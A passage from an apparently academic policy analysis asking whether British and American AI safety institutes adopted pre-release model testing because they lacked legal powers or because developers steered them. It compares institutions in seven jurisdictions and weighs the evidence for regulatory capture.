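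Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought an agency closer to the president might gain prominence and money. Both may happen, since an agency can become more influential inside government while the public learns less of what it finds.

The lack of a statute only partly explains how this could happen so easily. UK AISI has no statute either, yet it kept publishing uncomfortable results through changes of government, name and department. Its ministers were equally free to silence it but did not. Not every statute would have protected CAISI, since NIST has one and it did not stop the White House from instructing a centre inside NIST. A legal duty to publish might have helped, because officials would then have needed Congress to lift it.

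The halt to the reports is also evidence of why testing lasted in the United States. The selection reading of institutional fit depends on testing bringing an agency recruits and money. But the American agency kept testing even after it lost its public audience, much of its leadership and any prospect of quick growth. Officials seem to have wanted the results for themselves, which suggests that testing lasted because the information was valuable rather than because it helped the agency's reputation.

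### The regress

The fit explanation attributes testing to the agencies' lack of legal powers but leaves that lack unexplained. This objection is serious, but it does not refute the explanation by itself, because every causal explanation stops somewhere. A missing gas supply can explain why a family cooks on a camping stove, even if nobody knows why the gas is off. But if the landlord cut off the gas to sell them the stove, his scheme explains both. Similarly, fit would be a poor explanation if the agencies had been denied powers so that they would turn to testing.

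The evidence suggests that in Britain in 2023 the government's preference for managing AI without new law led to testing indirectly, through institutional fit. The preference left the new agency without legal powers, and testing was something such an agency could do. That preference was not itself a reason to choose testing, since the white paper was equally compatible with a body that only advised regulators. The white paper also included a promise of a separate central unit to watch for risks and support regulators, and the department set that unit up alongside the institute.

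Reynolds and Narayan both argue that Britain can do little to companies based elsewhere. If this is true, the developers' location also explains why legal powers looked unattractive and why testing by consent became the practical alternative. But it cannot have been decisive in 2023, when Camrose expected binding rules to come, or when Labour promised them. If developers worked against legislation and offered testing in its place, their influence would have caused both the lack of legal powers and the choice of testing, and institutional fit would explain little.

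The agencies' lack of legal powers had originally favoured testing, and by 2026 testing had itself become a reason not to legislate. Ritchie reports the argument that Britain needs no extra layer of protection because UK AISI already provides it, but rejects this because the institute has no powers. Officials also hesitate to create a regulator, partly because they fear it would endanger the institute's voluntary testing and early access.

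An arrangement like this can last a long time even if nobody preferred it at the start. This makes institutional fit a more plausible explanation of why testing persisted, but it also means that the lack of powers is no longer an independent cause that could explain it alone. Ministers' stated reasons for not legislating changed between 2023 and 2026, from the shortage of evidence to the success of the voluntary method and then to the danger of losing access, but the policy changed far less. Either ministers kept finding new grounds for a conclusion they already held, or they had more to lose by changing course as the institute became more valuable.

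The proposals of 2026 count against the stronger versions of the fit argument. If testing were mainly a substitute for legal powers, people who wanted those powers should have been ready to give testing up, but none of them treated it as something a government does only until it can do more. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel access so that testing works better, and the MPs want to protect the testing institute's expertise while adding laws around it. Camrose, who expected binding rules, saw testing as the way to design them. All of them were speaking after the testing institute existed, or was about to grow, and may have taken its main activity for granted.

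## Other tasks and other countries

In November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the British institute's functions. Besides testing, it suggested a channel for academics and the public to report harms from AI, a panel of outside experts, and a collection of data on how people use AI systems. Premise 5 of the institutional fit argument is that such tasks suited the agency less well than testing did. One way to check this premise is to compare the tasks. Another is to look at other countries, several of which set up AI bodies with different tasks or powers.

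### Six other jobs for a body without powers

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the tasks open to the new agencies, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Core task | Needed from developers | Staff | Needs a law? | Speed | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Unreleased models | Many machine-learning specialists | No | First tests within months | Findings about named models, sometimes before the public can use them |
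| Writing voluntary standards | Little | A small team and many outside experts | No | A year or more | Documents that mostly specialists read |
| Collecting incident reports | Nothing for the public's reports, but candour about companies' own incidents | A small team | Probably, for companies' own incidents | Quick to open, slow to fill | Strong after a serious incident |
| Funding research | Usually nothing | Very few | No | Grants in months, results in years | Scattered, and universities get the credit |
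| Reviewing safety frameworks | Published documents, and internal records for a proper check | A small team | Probably, for the internal records | Quick once frameworks exist | Comparisons between companies |
| Studying products in use | Usage data, unless the agency runs its own surveys | Social scientists and statisticians | No | Months to a year | Findings that ordinary users can recognise |
| Building a national model | Nothing | Many engineers and a lot of computing power | No | A year or more | A working product, probably behind the best |

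A body without powers could have started any of these in 2023, so the lack of legislation doesn't explain the choice of testing over the rest. It does rule out some other tasks. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that developers register each frontier model with the government before release and supply details such as its size, its training data and the results of any evaluations. Their scheme has no licences or mandatory standards, but it relies on fines for developers that fail to register and on a duty for businesses to use only registered models. An agency without powers can impose neither, so it could run only a voluntary registry, which would hold only what developers chose to put in it.

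After testing, writing voluntary standards best suits an agency without legal powers. It requires no legislation and little access to models. NIST had already shown that a government body could write such standards for AI when it published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after about 18 months of drafting and consultation. But standards were a less obvious job for a new centre inside NIST, because NIST was already writing them.

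Incident reporting is harder without a regulator to support it. NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, although it cannot punish anyone. The system works partly because the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, often waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Britain had no AI regulator in 2023 that could offer developers a similar bargain. The institute could still have collected reports from the public, but these would have concerned products already on sale, and ministers were worried about unreleased models.

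Safety frameworks are documents in which developers describe the dangers they look for and what they will do if they find them. In the spring of 2023, there were almost none for an agency to review, and Anthropic published its first that September. By late spring 2024, reviewing them was a realistic task because 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, but the British institute had already hired testers and built tests.

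Research grants need very few officials, but the expertise they pay for stays in universities. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Select Committee in September 2023 that the taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", by which he meant people inside government who understood frontier AI. Studying products in use would have built capacity too, though of another kind. At the same hearing Baroness Harding complained that Hogarth seemed to be building a single-discipline team and that its advisory board had no ethicist. Hogarth asked for patience, since the work was 11 weeks old, and said that the national security risks were urgent. The institute did later hire social scientists, so testing never excluded this work completely. (Whether reviewing products would protect people better than testing the models inside them is a question about the merits of testing.)

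A national model would have been the most expensive choice. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that makes openly available models, told the committee that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train. One such model would have used up most of the taskforce's £100 million, and Hogarth expected about ten models of that scale to exist by mid-2024. Cheaper models were possible, and Brooks mentioned one, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, that rivalled GPT-3.5, though his company had an interest in governments paying for open models. A government team building a second-rank model would also have struggled to recruit, because engineers could have built better ones at companies that, by Hogarth's account, paid ten times as much.

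Testing therefore does best on visible results. An agency that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can tell ministers something specific that usually nobody else outside the company could have told them. Testing probably also does best at attracting frontier researchers, though money and political backing mattered a lot there. It only ties on law. It does worst on access, since a developer can end pre-deployment testing by refusing, and only a national model clearly needs more staff. Premise 5 is therefore true for officials who care more about quick, striking results than about low cost and independence from companies. Officials preparing an international summit might well have had those priorities, but the priorities did not come from the agency's lack of powers.

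In Britain, some of the other tasks were also already taken. Viscount Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee in November 2023 that the department's central risk function watched for emerging dangers and that a separate AI Standards Hub developed expertise in standards. Sam Cannicott, an official at the same hearing, said that the evaluation of frontier models "really only sits in the hands of industry". An institute looking for useful work that no other public body was doing could have chosen testing whatever its powers. Among the criticisms of the first institutes, Araujo and colleagues list that they might repeat the work of existing standards bodies.

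### How the British taskforce changed its task

The British taskforce is a cleaner comparison because its main task changed while its powers stayed the same. The UK government announced it on 24 April 2023 in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Its purpose was "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The £100 million was for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, and ministers expected the first pilots within six months. They modelled the body on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines.

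This agenda drew on earlier advice. Lizzie Greenhalgh told the Lords that insights from the AI Council had helped to drive the creation of the taskforce. The aims in the council's *Foundation Models Policy Paper* included building up British companies, encouraging responsible adoption and securing access to capabilities that mattered for national security. But safety was part of the plan from the beginning. In the April announcement the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop, and said the taskforce would prioritise them. The later change was in emphasis and method, because a reader in April could have taken "safety" to mean reliable products for the health service.

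The taskforce's emphasis moved quickly towards safety. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentioned risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The companies agreed to work with the taskforce, though the statement still linked it to better public services. Less than three weeks later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) presented the same £100 million as spending on AI safety and announced the early access to models and the coming summit. On 18 June the government announced Hogarth's appointment and said that safety research in the run-up to the summit would be a key focus of the taskforce (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

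The change was still incomplete in the autumn. Donelan told MPs on 19 September that the team's new name, Frontier AI Taskforce, acknowledged its role in evaluating risk, but she still gave it the jobs of strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses for the public sector (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Hogarth denied having dropped the opportunities of AI and called the order of work "a sequencing challenge", in which the national security risks came first. The second stage did not follow, at least inside the same body. In *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, Markson (2023) reported on 3 November that the new institute would keep the safety research and evaluations, and that the department would take over adoption and national capability.

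The taskforce had no powers over companies in April or November. It was small and new throughout, and the government had preferred to do without an AI law since March. A constant condition cannot explain a change, so the lack of powers did not cause the shift to testing.

Several other things did change that spring. Ministers became more worried about extreme risks. Sunak told the June audience that AI's own pioneers were warning of such dangers. Two weeks earlier, the heads of the same three developers had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The developers also promised access to their models, which made testing practical. The summit then gave the taskforce a deadline. Seven weeks before it, Hogarth told the Lords that the deadline was a reason to concentrate on safety. Finally, the taskforce gained a chair and its first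 researchers, who knew about evaluation.

The worry about risk probably came first, since it explains both the summit and the request for access. A change of minister seems a less likely explanation. Sunak was Prime Minister throughout. Chloe Smith was technology secretary in May and June, while Donelan was on maternity leave, but Donelan launched the taskforce in April and was back when it was renamed.

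The lack of powers may still have shaped how ministers responded to their new worry, even though it does not explain why the worry arose when it did. The European Union offers a rough comparison, because it was already negotiating an AI law when the same worry arose there. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and during 2023 the negotiators added legal duties for the makers of the most powerful ones. Britain, which had just decided against a law, funded a team of researchers. The comparison supports a modest version of the fit argument, in which the available means shaped the response to a concern that had other causes. It does not explain why the British team chose to test models over other voluntary work.

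The original task suited public bodies badly, but it did not disappear. In February 2024 a Lords committee criticised the government's approach as too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and asked for more attention to opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The government later created a Sovereign AI Unit, whose remit includes language models. When Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland had launched national models, a minister replied that the priority was access to the best models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. By June 2026 the start-up Cosine was planning a British frontier model with backing from several banks and the defence company BAE Systems, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip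 backing*. In July the government gave AI strategy and public-sector adoption to a new taskforce under Lord Vallance, while the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* listed the AI Security Institute as a separate responsibility.

Britain went on pursuing its April 2023 aims through other bodies, which did not need powers over developers either. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, gave the Lords a better reason for separating the two kinds of work. He said an organisation can absorb a new technology by placing experts with the teams that will use it or by gathering them in one central group. A central group gains deep expertise quickly but struggles to spread it, so it is well suited to testing models but not to helping hospitals or call centres use them. This is an argument from institutional fit, but it concerns how the team is organised, and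 a regulator with full powers could be organised the same way.

### Japan and Canada

Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, also lacks legal powers. Araujo and colleagues list its activities as evaluations and the development of standards. But the institute reportedly said it would not do its own research and development, unlike its British counterpart. Its best-known early products were two guides, published in September 2024, on what an AI safety evaluation should cover and how to attack a model to find its weaknesses. The guides help companies and other testers do this work, much like the voluntary standards in the table.

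Canada moved further away from testing. In October 2024, before its institute had opened, Araujo and colleagues listed the institute's activity as evaluations, based on an agreement with Britain. The institute opened the following month and has mainly funded research, much of it through existing research organisations. Canada did not lack talent. Yoshua Bengio, who advised the British taskforce and led its international scientific report, works in Montreal, and Canadian universities trained many of the field's leading researchers.

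Money does not explain the choice either. Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, which is not far below the American agency's 2024 budget. The more obvious difference is that developers seem to deal with their home governments first. Britain had Google DeepMind in London and had asked the other developers for access before any other country had a similar body. A Canadian tester would have had to win the same access from foreign companies while having much less to offer them.

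Singapore also began with research. It turned a digital trust centre, set up in 2022 with about $37 million, into its AI safety institute. Three governments without powers over frontier developers therefore started with research or guidance. This shows that these tasks were practical and that bodies like theirs can survive on such work, and it weakens the claim in premise 5 that the alternatives fitted badly.

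### Where the law gives powers

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers over developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to look for and reduce serious risks. The office can check their work, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these requirements. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model taken off the market. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can commission independent evaluators and give them access to source code, which is far more than UK AISI can insist on.

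Testing is nonetheless a reserve power. The Act lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and says that these would continue much as before. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluations unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, which may be another reason to start with documents.

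The office has begun by asking questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test of the rules. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There seems to be no public sign that the office has ordered an evaluation yet. Four months is a short time, and an investigation that starts with documents could still lead to a test. So far, though, the record fits the prediction that testing loses its priority once an agency can ask for other things.

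China uses testing as a condition of market entry. Since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document sets out the requirements, which include a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on a set of questions that the model should not answer. Companies do most of this testing themselves or hire someone to do it, though press reports in 2024 described officials questioning models directly. Many of the questions concern political content, so the assessments measure something quite different from how much a model could help someone build a weapon. But they still test how well a model's safeguards hold, and the state that requires them has ample powers.

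California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek fines, but they do not have to give the state a model to test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also finds that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, because it needs people who can judge the companies' claims.

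### Powers and testing in seven places

Placing the seven jurisdictions in a grid shows how closely a lack of powers goes with testing.

| | Testing is the main work | Other work comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **No powers over developers** | Britain, United States | Japan (guidance for testers), Canada (research grants) |
| **Legal powers over developers** | China (assessment before release) | EU (documents and discussions, with testing in reserve), California (publication and incident reports) |

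If a lack of powers led to testing, Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada would all be on the left, and China, the EU and California on the right. Four of the seven fit this pattern, about as many as would by chance. The EU and Japan arguably belong on the left, because Araujo and colleagues list evaluations among the activities of both the EU AI Office and the Japanese institute. Moving both would leave the count at four.

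Seven cases cannot prove much, particularly when some copied others. But they do show that a body without legal powers can do something other than test, as Canada's does, and that a state with such powers can make testing central, as China does. The claim that lacking powers leads to testing is therefore false as a general rule.

Legal powers may still affect who tests models, more than whether anyone does. In China, the EU and California, the law puts much of the work on developers, which must assess their own models and then show or publish the results. British and American officials cannot require that, so their own researchers have to find out what a model can do. Only two of these bodies mainly test unreleased frontier models, and neither has legal powers.

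Even this version needs a second condition, because the Japanese and Canadian agencies also lacked legal powers and did not build large testing teams. The American and British agencies had a group of frontier developers willing to hand over their models, which the other two mostly lacked.

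## Developer influence as the rival explanation

The rival explanation is that developers steered governments towards testing and away from legal powers. On this account, testing suits a powerless agency because the companies wanted both. When the British government set out to deal with frontier AI in the spring of 2023, the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher. The people who understood the technology best worked for the companies that sold it. Those companies' staff had already developed a way to handle the most frightening risks, by testing models for dangerous abilities, and their chief executives were soon promising ministers access to their models. Testing was a small burden on the companies. It left their products, prices, training data and business models alone, and they could stop it by withholding a model. It also gave ministers something to show a worried public,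 and once the testers had earned respect, their existence became an argument against passing a law.

Business people have reasoned like this before. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the railroad commission satisfied the popular clamour for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would shield the industry from hostile legislation. As Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads controlled the commission, but it records only what one interested observer expected. No comparable letter from an AI developer seems to have become public, so the case for developer influence is circumstantial.

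### How to recognise capture

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 version, established companies welcome heavy regulation because it keeps newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. This is a fair objection to Stigler's version, but it does not apply to the account here, in which developers liked testing because it was a light burden.

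Officials can also serve an industry without bribes, job offers or threats. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a study of the American regulators who loosened the rules on banks before the crash, the law professor James Kwak explained that regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people with high status and people in their social networks. He quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who used "cognitive regulatory capture" for officials who take on an industry's aims and its view of reality "as if by osmosis". Adair Turner, then chair of Britain's financial regulator, applied a similar phrase to supervisors who solved problems together with a bank instead of enforcing the rules. UK AISI works with developers in a similar way, though it has no rules to enforce, and several of its senior staff came from those companies.

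In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak wrote that the hard part of proving cultural capture was distinguishing it from plain ideology, where officials act on their own views about the world. A tester who left OpenAI believing in model testing may have picked up the belief there or joined OpenAI because of it.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, sets three requirements for showing capture in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014). A researcher needs a model of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and evidence of industry action that could plausibly have caused the shift. The model of the public interest matters more for judging a policy than for explaining it. If developers had talked ministers into a policy that served the public well, their influence would still be the cause.

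That model is hard to supply for AI policy. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, that one can look for the public interest in the statutes a legislature has passed, and count it as capture when special interests bend policy away from them. Neither Britain nor the United States has a statute on frontier models. The nearest British substitute is the manifesto on which Labour won the 2024 election, which promised binding rules on the most powerful models. By that standard, the government's failure to legislate looks like a shift away from the public interest, but testing does not, since Labour also wanted to strengthen the institute. Testing in 2023 gave governments some independent scrutiny of frontier models where they had almost none, which is hard to describe as a shift towards the industry unless ministers would otherwise have done something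 stricter.

### The proposal of May 2023

The best evidence that developers supplied the method is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published in May 2023, a month after the government announced the taskforce and about six months before the institute opened. The paper argued that developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxicity, and should extend such tests to risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, meaning whether they were inclined to use those capabilities to cause harm. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, help acquire weapons, manipulate people and spread copies of itself. UK AISI's cyber, chemical, biological and autonomy tests closely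 resemble this list.

Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for developers. Ten were at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Several authors were also involved in the new agencies, among them Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI. The paper urged developers to educate policymakers and join discussions about standards. In the same month, the heads of the three companies met Rishi Sunak, and the companies promised early access in June, a sequence that fits the developer influence explanation.

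The paper's proposals fit the critic's story less well. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers and independent auditors to do the testing, and wrote that nothing could replace a developer's own evaluations. They wanted governments to track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside evaluation, make external audits compulsory and write the tests into regulation, so that models posing extreme risks would not reach the public. They suggested that rules might set a minimum testing period before release, and that a regulator or auditor might one day have to approve risky training runs. Britain did almost the reverse, setting up a government laboratory to run the tests and requiring nothing of the companies.

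If the paper influenced ministers, they took its method but dropped its legal duties, so its influence cannot explain why the agencies had no powers. Not all company leaders opposed legal powers, either. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models and require independent audits. Altman may have been less committed to this than he seemed, since companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, but he did propose a licensing agency to legislators.

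The paper would look largely the same if institutional fit alone were true. A new agency in a hurry would borrow an existing method, and in 2023 most people who knew how to test frontier models for dangerous abilities worked for developers or depended on their cooperation. Evidence of who first suggested that government should use such tests would separate the two explanations. The paper thanks the participants in two events of February 2023, including a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations that Leung helped to organise. Both took place two months before ministers announced the taskforce. Nobody seems to have published the guest list, but if British officials attended, they encountered the method alongside developers' staff before they had an agency to use it.

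Developers kept contributing to the method afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, published a paper on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) that October. It published early best practices for safety evaluations in July 2024 and a taxonomy of pre-deployment evaluations that December. By then the British institute had been testing for months. The forum may have influenced how agencies test, but these papers came too late to explain why they started.

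### What lobbying can and cannot show

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of how AI companies influence American policy. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. One researcher showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and then asked for examples. The six channels that came up most often all have some counterpart in the history of testing, though one of these counterparts is weak.

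| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Nearest counterpart in the history of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (framing the problems and solutions that officials consider) | 15 | Developers' staff helped to write the 2023 proposal |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, events) | 13 | Three chief executives met the Prime Minister in May 2023 |
| Academic capture (funding and jobs that shape research) | 10 | Outside researchers rely on developers for models and computing power |
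| Information management (withholding or selecting information) | 9 | Developers decide what the testers see |
| Status (deference to technical or social standing) | 7 | Officials prize people who have built frontier models |
| Media capture | 7 | Company documents shape much of the coverage of test results |

The counts measure how many experts recognised a channel when shown a list, not how well it worked. The researchers chose a small sample based on expertise and referrals. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about rules that were too weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

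Some of the interviews count against the idea that developers wanted governments to test their models. Three experts said that companies had pushed for regulation of particular uses of AI instead of the general-purpose systems underneath, but pre-deployment testing focuses officials on those systems. No interviewee suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of the institutions that govern AI, which would seem to include the design of a new agency without legal powers. However, the interviews took place only a few months after the American institute began, so its design may not yet have drawn much notice.

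Wei and colleagues also collected figures on lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. Companies would have lobbied just as hard if governments had chosen testing for its convenience, so the amount of lobbying is weak evidence of why governments chose it. Access to officials also doesn't guarantee influence. Industry had most of the meetings in Brussels and fought the rules on general-purpose models, yet the EU passed a law that gave its AI Office real powers over developers.

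Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in press coverage instead. They defined 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 articles from around the final EU negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common were narratives that portray regulation as red tape or a brake on innovation, along with contentious readings of copyright, privacy, competition and labour law. The study records what companies and their allies did and said, but does not measure whether it changed any decision. Its main theme is opposition to rules, and a government persuaded by that argument could just as easily have done nothing as tested models.

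### Developers as reluctant sponsors

Most large developers reportedly withheld models in spring 2024 after promising access, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in 2026. This counts somewhat against the claim that developers steered governments towards testing, since one might then expect them to be its most reliable supporters. But a company might well like a scheme that it can praise in public and skip when a launch is near. Withheld access is also consistent with institutional fit, since an agency without legal powers should expect refusals. The evidence mainly rules out a cruder version of developer influence, in which companies wanted the testing for its own sake.

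People outside the companies also wanted testing. Eight of the May 2023 paper's 21 authors came from universities, think tanks and non-profits, and ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. Critics can answer that these outsiders were less independent than they look. ARC Evals could test the models early only because OpenAI and Anthropic let it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, without changing anyone's mind. But sincere beliefs could also work against a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two OpenAI authors, left the company in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Some company researchers who promoted testing were trying to restrain their employers, and it would be odd to count their success as capture.

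In 2026 the American government acted against developers, most visibly when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials who serve an industry's interests rarely do that, but the episode is only limited evidence against the developer influence explanation. The administration was quarrelling with Anthropic in particular while staying on good terms with Meta and Nvidia, and it used export law rather than the testing agency. The episode also came three years after Britain and the United States took up testing. Institutional fit makes no prediction about such a quarrel, so the episode gives little help in choosing between the explanations.

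Research on capture raises a more general difficulty for the developer influence explanation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to capture because officials who know they lack expertise seek it from people who work for dominant companies with their own interests. Wei and colleagues accordingly recommend building technical expertise inside government, and mention fuller funding for NIST as one way to do it. UK AISI has done something close to this by hiring more than a hundred technical staff to examine models directly. Recruits from developers may bring the companies' outlook with them, but a ministry with one researcher was surely easier for companies to influence.

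### Influence on the method

Developers could have influenced which method the agencies chose, which risks the agencies test for, or the decision to give them no legal powers. The evidence differs for each, and so do the consequences for the institutional fit argument.

Developers' staff clearly helped invent and refine the tests, but that doesn't show that their influence led governments to adopt them. Governments may have chosen testing because they needed to know what the models could do, even if developers designed the tests and promoted them. Developer influence would explain the choice if governments would otherwise have chosen something better. In Britain, the obvious alternatives were the legal duties that company researchers had themselves recommended and the other tasks open to an agency without legal powers.

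Some evidence suggests that ministers wanted testing to be more independent than the companies had proposed. Ian Hogarth argued for the taskforce on the grounds that AI companies should not mark their own homework, whereas the May 2023 paper gave the companies' own tests a central place. A government laboratory with its own staff was a more intrusive form of testing. If developers' influence had been decisive, ministers would more likely have paid outside auditors or accepted the companies' reports.

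### Influence on the risks

Developers might gain from what model testing leaves out. Shevlane and colleagues excluded structural risks, which arise from how AI systems interact with wider social, political and economic forces. They gave a technical reason, that testing a model reveals less about harms that depend on factors outside it. They also excluded harms from models performing important tasks badly, which they thought existing tests could handle. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety priorities rest largely on company-led initiatives and technical research, and so neglect harms such as addiction and the loss of skills. Those harms come from ordinary use of profitable products.

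Institutional fit would produce much the same pattern. An agency can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with a cyber attack, but not whether office workers are losing the ability to write. That would require years of data on use, much of which companies hold. Ministers also had their own reasons to care about national security. UK AISI's original brief was wider than the American one, although the two agencies dealt with mostly the same companies. A list of neglected harms is not enough to show that companies caused the neglect.

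Developers may have had more influence a step earlier, when ministers became more worried about extreme risks. The British taskforce turned to testing after this, and the companies had helped to spread the worry, especially when their heads signed the statement on extinction. If the warnings led Sunak to seek tests, developers influenced the choice of testing indirectly. Critics sometimes suspect that the companies wanted to draw attention away from present harms and towards distant catastrophes. But independent scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, gave the same warning, so ministers might have worried almost as much if the companies had kept quiet. The fear also hurt the companies later, since a government that thinks a model could be a weapon has a reason to restrict it.

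This is the best British evidence for developer influence in 2023. Institutional fit cannot explain it, because a lack of legal powers gives an agency no particular reason to fear extinction. But while the evidence helps explain why officials wanted to know more about frontier models, it doesn't explain why they chose testing to find out.

### Influence on the lack of powers

If developers persuaded governments not to give the agencies powers, their influence led to testing through institutional fit. Lacking powers, the agencies would have looked for useful work that companies would consent to, and settled on testing. The first five premises of the fit argument could all be true, and the fit could even have caused the agencies to test, but the lobbying would be the underlying cause. The developers would only have had to oppose powers, without favouring testing or even thinking about it.

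The evidence for developer influence in Britain in 2023 is thin. The government had already decided against a new AI law before the chief executives met Sunak. Companies could have lobbied earlier, and the belief that regulation stifles innovation, which Birhane and colleagues often found in the press, suited them. But a Conservative government was inclined to distrust new regulation anyway, so Kwak's difficulty in separating capture from ideology applies here.

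Companies did try to limit legal powers elsewhere. Altman said, on the visit to London when he met Sunak, that OpenAI might have to stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI law under negotiation there. He withdrew the remark within days. In the United States, Congress passed no law on frontier models, which suited a rapidly growing number of lobbyists. Carpenter and Moss caution against inferring capture from such outcomes. When policy stays the same, the cause may be capture, but it may also be inertia, broad public support, or features of the American system such as the filibuster, the two chambers of Congress and the presidential veto. An American president who wanted a testing agency in 2023 would probably have had to create it without new powers whatever the companies did.

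Developer influence is much easier to see in 2026. On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He had discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text.

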